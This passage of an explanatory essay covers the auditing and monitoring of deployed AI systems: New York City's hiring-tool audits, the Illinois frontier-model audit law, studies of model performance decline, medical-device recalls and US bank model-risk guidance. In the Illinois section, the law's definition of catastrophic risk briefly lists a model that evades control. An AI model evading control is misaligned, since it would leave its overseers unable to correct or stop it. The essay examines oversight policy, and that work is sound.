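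Rao and colleagues collected these barriers from statements and publications and did not measure which matters most. Money alone would probably not solve the missing allergies problem, because a richer hospital still wouldn't know when the developer updates the model. A standard that required suppliers to announce updates and report errors in a common format would help more. Hospitals could see updates and errors more easily, spend less on their own checks and compare suppliers before buying, which would give suppliers a reason to improve.

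### How much monitoring takes place

Nobody has a good count of how many deployed AI systems are monitored. For medicine, Dolin and colleagues rely on a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA. They describe existing monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive".

The 9% is the share of tools with a surveillance plan, so it could overstate or understate how many are actually monitored. A hospital may carefully monitor a tool whose maker never filed a plan, as Stanford Health Care does with plans of its own. A maker may also file a plan that nobody follows. The figure excludes models that never went through the agency, such as those a hospital builds for itself. It is decent evidence that makers seldom committed to surveillance, but researchers would learn more about actual monitoring by asking hospitals when they last calculated a tool's error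 rate, what the result was and what they did about it.

A survey also needs a list of the systems in use, which even governments struggle to compile. New York City relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to an article on the state comptroller's review of AI in the city's government (City & State New York, 2026). A city spokesperson responded that the yearly list published in March contained a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies use more AI, or only that they report more of it.

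### New York City's yearly hiring audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of commercial AI. Its Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

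New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group. This is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 calls for further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied with it but may be breaking other laws.

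*Null Compliance* examined compliance with the law about five months after it took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits for 18 employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%). This does not show that the others broke the law. Some may not use such tools or may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. Others may have posted an audit where the investigators could not find it, or kept a bad one secret. The researchers introduced the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

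The law's definition of a covered tool is the main cause. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. If an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and work experience 20%, the tool isn't covered, but it would need an audit if the score's weight rose to 45% and the interview's fell to 35%. Only the employer knows the weights, and a job seeker has no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement of whether the law applies.

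Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80, and the employers' discretion may also explain this. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 therefore has a financial reason not to publish it. If 60 of 100 employers had good ratios and only they published, every published ratio would be good.

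Most employers also lease their tools from vendors, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the vendor's software or training data. The city put the duty on employers because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere. As a result, an employer can be responsible for a disparity that it can measure but cannot explain or fix.

The city's enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller examined the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement depended on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's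 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, but the comparison is still unusually good evidence about a regulator because both sides examined the same documents. The test calls are similar to the false names that ACME could plant to test its privacy scanner, because the callers knew what should have happened.

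The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department as much more aggressive under its new commissioner, with more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. Extra staff will help the department read audits properly, but extra staff alone can't reveal how much weight an employer gives a score. The promised interviews and demonstrations of tools are more likely to do that.

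### Illinois and the developers of frontier models

Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York require these companies to publish information about their risks but not to hire an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026, and its audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

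Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. The faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 would fall well outside this definition.

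The law requires more independence than many voluntary arrangements do. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year.

The company must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, it may require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may make the same redactions in the copy it sends to state officials, so they may be unable to repeat the auditor's analysis.

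The audit's main limitation is its scope. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as an audit of compliance with the framework requirements, and the company writes the framework and sets its thresholds. Suppose the company promises extra safeguards once a model succeeds in 80% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and its newest model succeeds in 75%. The auditor can confirm that the company kept its promise without judging whether 80% is too high. The auditor must also assess internal controls, and that assessment could reveal that a company ignores its safety staff.

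A yearly audit also leaves long gaps. If the auditor finishes in January and the company releases a new model in February, the next audit may be eleven months away. The company has to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries arrive sooner than an audit, but the company writes them itself.

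Vadlamani and colleagues call for auditing throughout development and deployment, with infrastructure for continuing oversight. For a frontier developer, this could mean that an outside evaluator tests each important new version, including those only the company's staff use, and sees serious incidents as the company records them. To protect the model from theft, the evaluator could run the tests on the company's computers and use a hash to check that it had tested the version in use.

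Companies have a legal reason to resist continuous verification, which would produce many more audit reports. Cooley warns that such reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and it advises developers to consider legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. *Null Compliance* describes the same conflict in New York, where no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish a bad result. Lawmakers could limit penalties for faults that a company reports promptly and repairs by a fixed date. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would give companies less reason to fix what auditors find.

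Someone also has to check the auditors. The Illinois General Assembly requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, but there are few accepted standards for the safety of frontier models. Illinois could copy the New York comptroller and have a second auditor re-examine a sample of each year's evidence. If the second auditor found 17 problems where the first had found one, the state would know it needed better auditors.

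## Does continuous monitoring protect better than a single assessment?

Auditors, live data feeds and second opinions all cost money, which is well spent only if repeated checks prevent harm that a single assessment would let through. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Systems that met the requirements at release often stop meeting them.
2. A single assessment cannot detect this.
3. Monitoring can detect it in time.
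4. Detection leads to correction.

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* makes a similar case, objecting that one-time validation with periodic surveillance assumes a system will change little if its surroundings change little. But many systems barely change, and scheduled reassessments may be enough for those that do. Some harm is too rare, slow or permanent for monitoring to prevent, and people may ignore an alarm or lack the authority to act on it.

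### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four common types of model on each of 32 data sets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They simulated thousands of releases at random dates. Each model trained on one year of data and made predictions for later dates without retraining. Performance declined as the model aged in 91% of the 128 combinations, even though the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes.

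*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the 91% figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will get worse. The figure also doesn't measure how large the declines were. Some of the models stayed accurate for several years. On one data set, a neural network began to fail after performing well for a year, while a simple linear model remained accurate.

Newer studies of medical models also find declines of very different sizes. Kopanitsa followed four unchanged hospital systems, all of which had met their acceptance criteria before release.

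| System | AUROC in validation | AUROC after the first six months | Calibration slope, before and after | Usual wait for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of inpatients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Bad outcomes within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 7–30 days |

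The diagnostic system ranked patients almost as well as before, while the scan-based one lost much of its advantage. Calibration had already worsened by an average of 0.08 across the four systems within three months of release, so a yearly audit would have found the change late.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, measured ageing over a longer period. Their models used records from 2005 to 2021 to predict suicide attempts among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. They compared old models with a new one trained in the year of the test:

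loss = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

A model trained on all the available records lost an average of 5.1% in performance after two years and 12.1% after eight. If a new model scored 0.80, the eight-year-old one would score about 0.76. Models trained on a single year's records lost more than 17% after eight years. The researchers' method, which prepares a model for a range of plausible changes, reduced the eight-year loss to 7.7%. Another method lost only 5.2%, but it was the least accurate from the start, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

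Two other studies show that models can degrade at very different speeds. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a model that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Within 52 weeks, its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on stored images, and the tools' outputs stayed stable for most findings.

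The X-ray result only weakly supports the objection that many fixed systems barely change. The study covered outputs at just one of two sites and did not check them against correct answers, and some of the researchers work for the company that supplies the monitoring platform. At one site, staff increasingly agreed with the tools over ten sessions. The researchers suspect that staff were becoming too trusting, which could make a system less safe even if the model never changes.

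Declining performance is common enough that a hospital shouldn't assume a model is stable just because nobody has changed it. But the evidence does not support a standard lifespan for models.

### What a single assessment can foresee

A test before release can estimate how fast a model is likely to lose accuracy, although it cannot detect future changes. A vendor can train a version of the model on records from 2018 and test it on records from each year from 2019 to 2025, much as Xiong and colleagues did. If accuracy stays acceptable for about 18 months, the vendor can plan the next assessment after 12 months.

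Planned updates often work. Retraining the Stack Exchange model every quarter largely restored its accuracy. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of four models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals. The study found that such models can remain effective for over a year. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, apparently describing the same study, says that the decline was most noticeable at one year. Yearly re-assessment might therefore have been frequent enough for these models, but only just.

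The closest comparison of scheduled and triggered action comes from the Dutch bank ING. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof et al., 2025) examines models that forecast how much processing power and memory the bank's servers will need over the next two weeks. It compares retraining them every month with retraining them only when software detects a change in the data. On 16 sets of measurements from about nine months of 2023, the two approaches were about equally accurate in most cases, but monthly retraining did better where the data changed quickly. Retraining only after a detected change mainly saved computing.

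Fixed schedules work less well for sudden changes. In the lactate example, the laboratory's change of units made the scores wrong overnight, and nobody could have predicted the date from old records. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes future changes will resemble past ones, so an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would need other precautions.

The main alternative to monitoring is therefore a series of planned assessments, and the two differ mainly in how long a fault can last before someone looks for it.

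### What a late check costs

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and its error rate jumps from 5% to 8%, adding 300 errors a day. If the jump is equally likely on any date, it comes on average halfway between two checks.

| Frequency of checks | Average delay | Extra errors before detection | Extra errors if right answers take 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 182.5 days | 54,750 | 63,750 |
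| Monthly | 15 days | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Daily | 0.5 days | 150 | 9,150 |

Monthly checks prevent about 50,000 errors per fault compared with a yearly audit. The 30-day wait for answers adds 9,000 errors per fault under either schedule, so a yearly audit allows about five times as many errors as monthly checks, rather than twelve times as many. An organisation that already checks monthly gains more from getting the answers sooner than from checking daily.

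The harm from false alarms can outweigh the benefit of very frequent checks. Suppose a real fault occurs once every two years, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the organisation switches the system off for two days after any alarm. During that time, staff make the decisions and get 10% wrong instead of the usual 5%, so each false alarm causes 1,000 extra errors.

Moving from yearly to monthly checks then prevents about 25,000 errors a year and causes about 550. Moving from monthly to daily checks prevents only about 2,200 more but causes about 17,700. Switching from monthly to daily checks would therefore do more harm than good unless the organisation used a stricter alarm limit or investigated before switching the system off.

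These figures assume that every check finds the fault. If people label 200 cases a month, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the rise from 5% to 8% only about half the time, and the average delay would grow by nearly a month. With 1,000 labelled cases, the test would detect it almost every time.

Monthly checks have a smaller advantage when a system declines gradually, as Kopanitsa's systems did. If the error rate climbs evenly from 5% to 8% over a year and the alarm limit is 6.5%, a monthly check detects the problem after about 16,000 extra errors, compared with 54,750 for a year-end audit.

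### Slow, rare and irreversible harm

Frequent checks help much less when the right answers take a year to arrive. In the same example, a one-year wait adds 109,500 errors under every schedule, bringing the total to 114,000 with monthly checks and 164,250 with a yearly audit.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated delays in getting the right answers for a system that handles 300 cases a day, with an alarm if precision fell by more than 5%. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began when the answers were available at once, but never sounded when they took a month to arrive. However, the simulation covered only about 33 days, so hardly any of the delayed answers could have arrived by the end. This result doesn't show that monitoring would fail over a longer period, but a warning about mental health outcomes could easily come a year late.

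Signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers can sometimes reveal that a model is getting worse. In Kopanitsa's study, missing and late inputs were visible before or alongside the loss of calibration. But these signals failed for the model in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), which predicts which customers will leave a mobile phone company. The model's precision fell sharply within months, and neither the population stability index nor the share of missing values explained why.

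The case for monitoring is weakest where failures are rare and permanent. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would clear healthy-looking X-rays without a radiologist. If the software missed an early tumour, the mistake might go unnoticed until the patient became ill. The hospital would also lose its usual way of finding mistakes, comparing radiologists' reports, because radiologists would no longer read these images.

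The paper suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. This could reveal that the software had started to miss tumours, which would protect later patients. It would probably come too late for patients who had already been wrongly cleared and whose X-rays were not in the sample. Monitoring therefore cannot replace a demanding test before release for this kind of harm.

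### From alarm to repair

Staff in Mayo Clinic's radiology department monitor 17 algorithms that they developed and that run more than 10,000 times a week (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). Weekly counts showed that two had stopped running. One, which maps nerve pathways in brain scans, no longer received images because someone had changed the description attached to them. Support staff ran it on request until engineers had updated the routing rules. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving images after changes to the surrounding technology. The team retired it because a suitable replacement was already in use.

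Neither model had become less accurate, and testing them on stored images before release could not have found either fault. Such failures can slow care. When a third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed to produce a result, the median time for specialists to finish the job rose from 19 to 44 minutes. But a count of zero is unusually easy to notice, and the team alerted to it could repair the system itself, whereas a hospital that buys its software may have to wait for the vendor.

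Many monitoring plans are less clear about what to do after an alarm. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, finds that guidance on thresholds for action, repairs and accountability is often incomplete. In one of the reviews it covers, 84% of frameworks for introducing AI in health care addressed planning, but only 24% addressed improvement after release.

Updating a model can also make it worse if nothing was wrong with it. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* tested several ways of updating a model on simulated patients. When the rate of deaths or other events stayed constant, every method left the model less well calibrated than not updating it. When the rate changed, the model without updates became steadily less accurate in its overall estimates of risk. Engineers should therefore confirm that an alarm is genuine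 before they retrain, although a real fault will continue while they check.

In the earlier example, each extra month between alarm and repair adds 9,000 errors, twice the average number that build up while waiting for a monthly check. An organisation that checks monthly but takes six months to repair a fault will do slightly worse on average than one that audits yearly and repairs faults within a week.

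### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls provide evidence about both the detection and the repair of faults. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. In November 2024, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years, so in most cases detection had not yet led to a completed correction.

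Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. This share may exaggerate how early faults appear, because devices cleared recently have had no time for a late recall. The study's survival estimates, which allow for this, put the share of devices with at least one recall at 3.4% after one year, 6.5% after three and 8.2% after five. The yearly risk therefore fell from 3.4 percentage points in the first year to about 0.9 in each of the fourth and fifth.

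The early peak in recalls seems better explained by faults already present at clearance than by ageing, since one would expect the risk to rise with time if ageing were the main cause. Most of these devices did not have to undergo a prospective trial on patients before reaching the market, and the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. The recall figures therefore support a stricter first assessment at least as strongly as they support monitoring. However, they would miss much of the ageing, because vendors can correct a declining model through an ordinary software update, which does not count as a recall.

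*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about validation. Of 903 devices, 43 were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. After adjustment for other device features, the evidence was much less certain. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high.

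The most common problem reported for the recalled devices was that people did not use them as the manufacturer expected. Such problems are hard to find before a device is in ordinary use, so this finding supports monitoring. The two studies examined largely the same devices, so they are not independent evidence.

### Why monitoring needs a first assessment

Defenders of the first assessment can also argue that monitoring depends on it for a baseline. The performance test of Dolin and colleagues subtracts current performance from performance before release. At Mayo Clinic, the limits for changes in patients and scanner settings come from the data used to develop each algorithm.

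Suppose the system with 10,000 daily decisions had an error rate of 8% from its first day, when the highest acceptable rate was 5%. A monitor that looks only for change would raise no alarm, although the system made 300 more errors than acceptable every day it ran. An absolute limit of 5% would expose the problem, but someone has to justify that limit, which is part of the job of an assessment. The limit is best set before release, because a company that sets it afterwards may choose one that its product already meets. Mökander and colleagues likewise describe the main purpose of an audit as showing adherence to a baseline defined in advance.

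The first assessment also justifies exposing people to the system, which monitoring cannot do because it starts after release. A silent trial on live data can run before release, but it is then a form of assessment.

A repaired model needs another assessment. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating all the original tests whenever engineers refine a model. If monitoring led to four updates a year, this would mean four more rounds of testing, even if none of the updates were a substantial modification under the AI Act.

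This is a strong argument against replacing the first assessment with monitoring. But it does not show that one assessment is enough, because a baseline helps detect change only if someone takes later measurements.

### Bank models

US bank regulators have long expected banks to validate models before use and monitor them afterwards. Their main guidance dated from 2011. In April 2026 they replaced it, along with older documents including a 1997 text on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

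The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps both validation and monitoring. Validation generally comes before a model's first use and examines its design, data and results. Monitoring then checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model. How often the bank checks depends on the model's importance and how quickly new data arrive.

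In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validation is complete. The guidance then recommends telling those affected about the model's limitations and adding controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Monitoring can therefore temporarily replace validation, but with tighter controls.

The guidance also addresses alarms that nobody acts on. It says the experts who challenge a model need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. An engineer who can only email the head of lending would lack that standing.

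The guidance is weaker than a legal requirement because regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agents as new and rapidly evolving. It therefore covers a large bank's credit model but not the bank's chat assistant.

Banks have long combined validation with continuous monitoring, which shows that the combination is practical. Their experience doesn't show whether it prevents more losses than validation alone, because regulators did not leave a comparable group of banks without monitoring.

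### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared the harm from similar AI systems under continuous monitoring and under a single assessment. The research on ageing measures how models decline, and the recall studies cover devices that were all subject to the same national rules. ING's comparison is the closest, but it tested retraining schedules on server forecasts and involved no audit or risk to people.

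A fair trial would give every system the same first assessment. For example, 60 hospitals could introduce the same model for predicting patient deterioration. Thirty, chosen at random, would check it monthly, and the other 30 would reassess it yearly. Each hospital would name someone with the power to switch the model off. Researchers would count wrong scores, missed deteriorations, false alarms, staff hours and the days from each fault to its repair.

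If each hospital had one local fault every two years, a two-year trial would include about 30 faults in each group. That could be enough to compare how long faults last, but probably not to detect a difference in deaths. The researchers would also need a separate way of finding faults in both groups, such as an expert review of every hospital's records at the end. Otherwise the hospitals that checked more often would appear to have more faults just because they found more of them.
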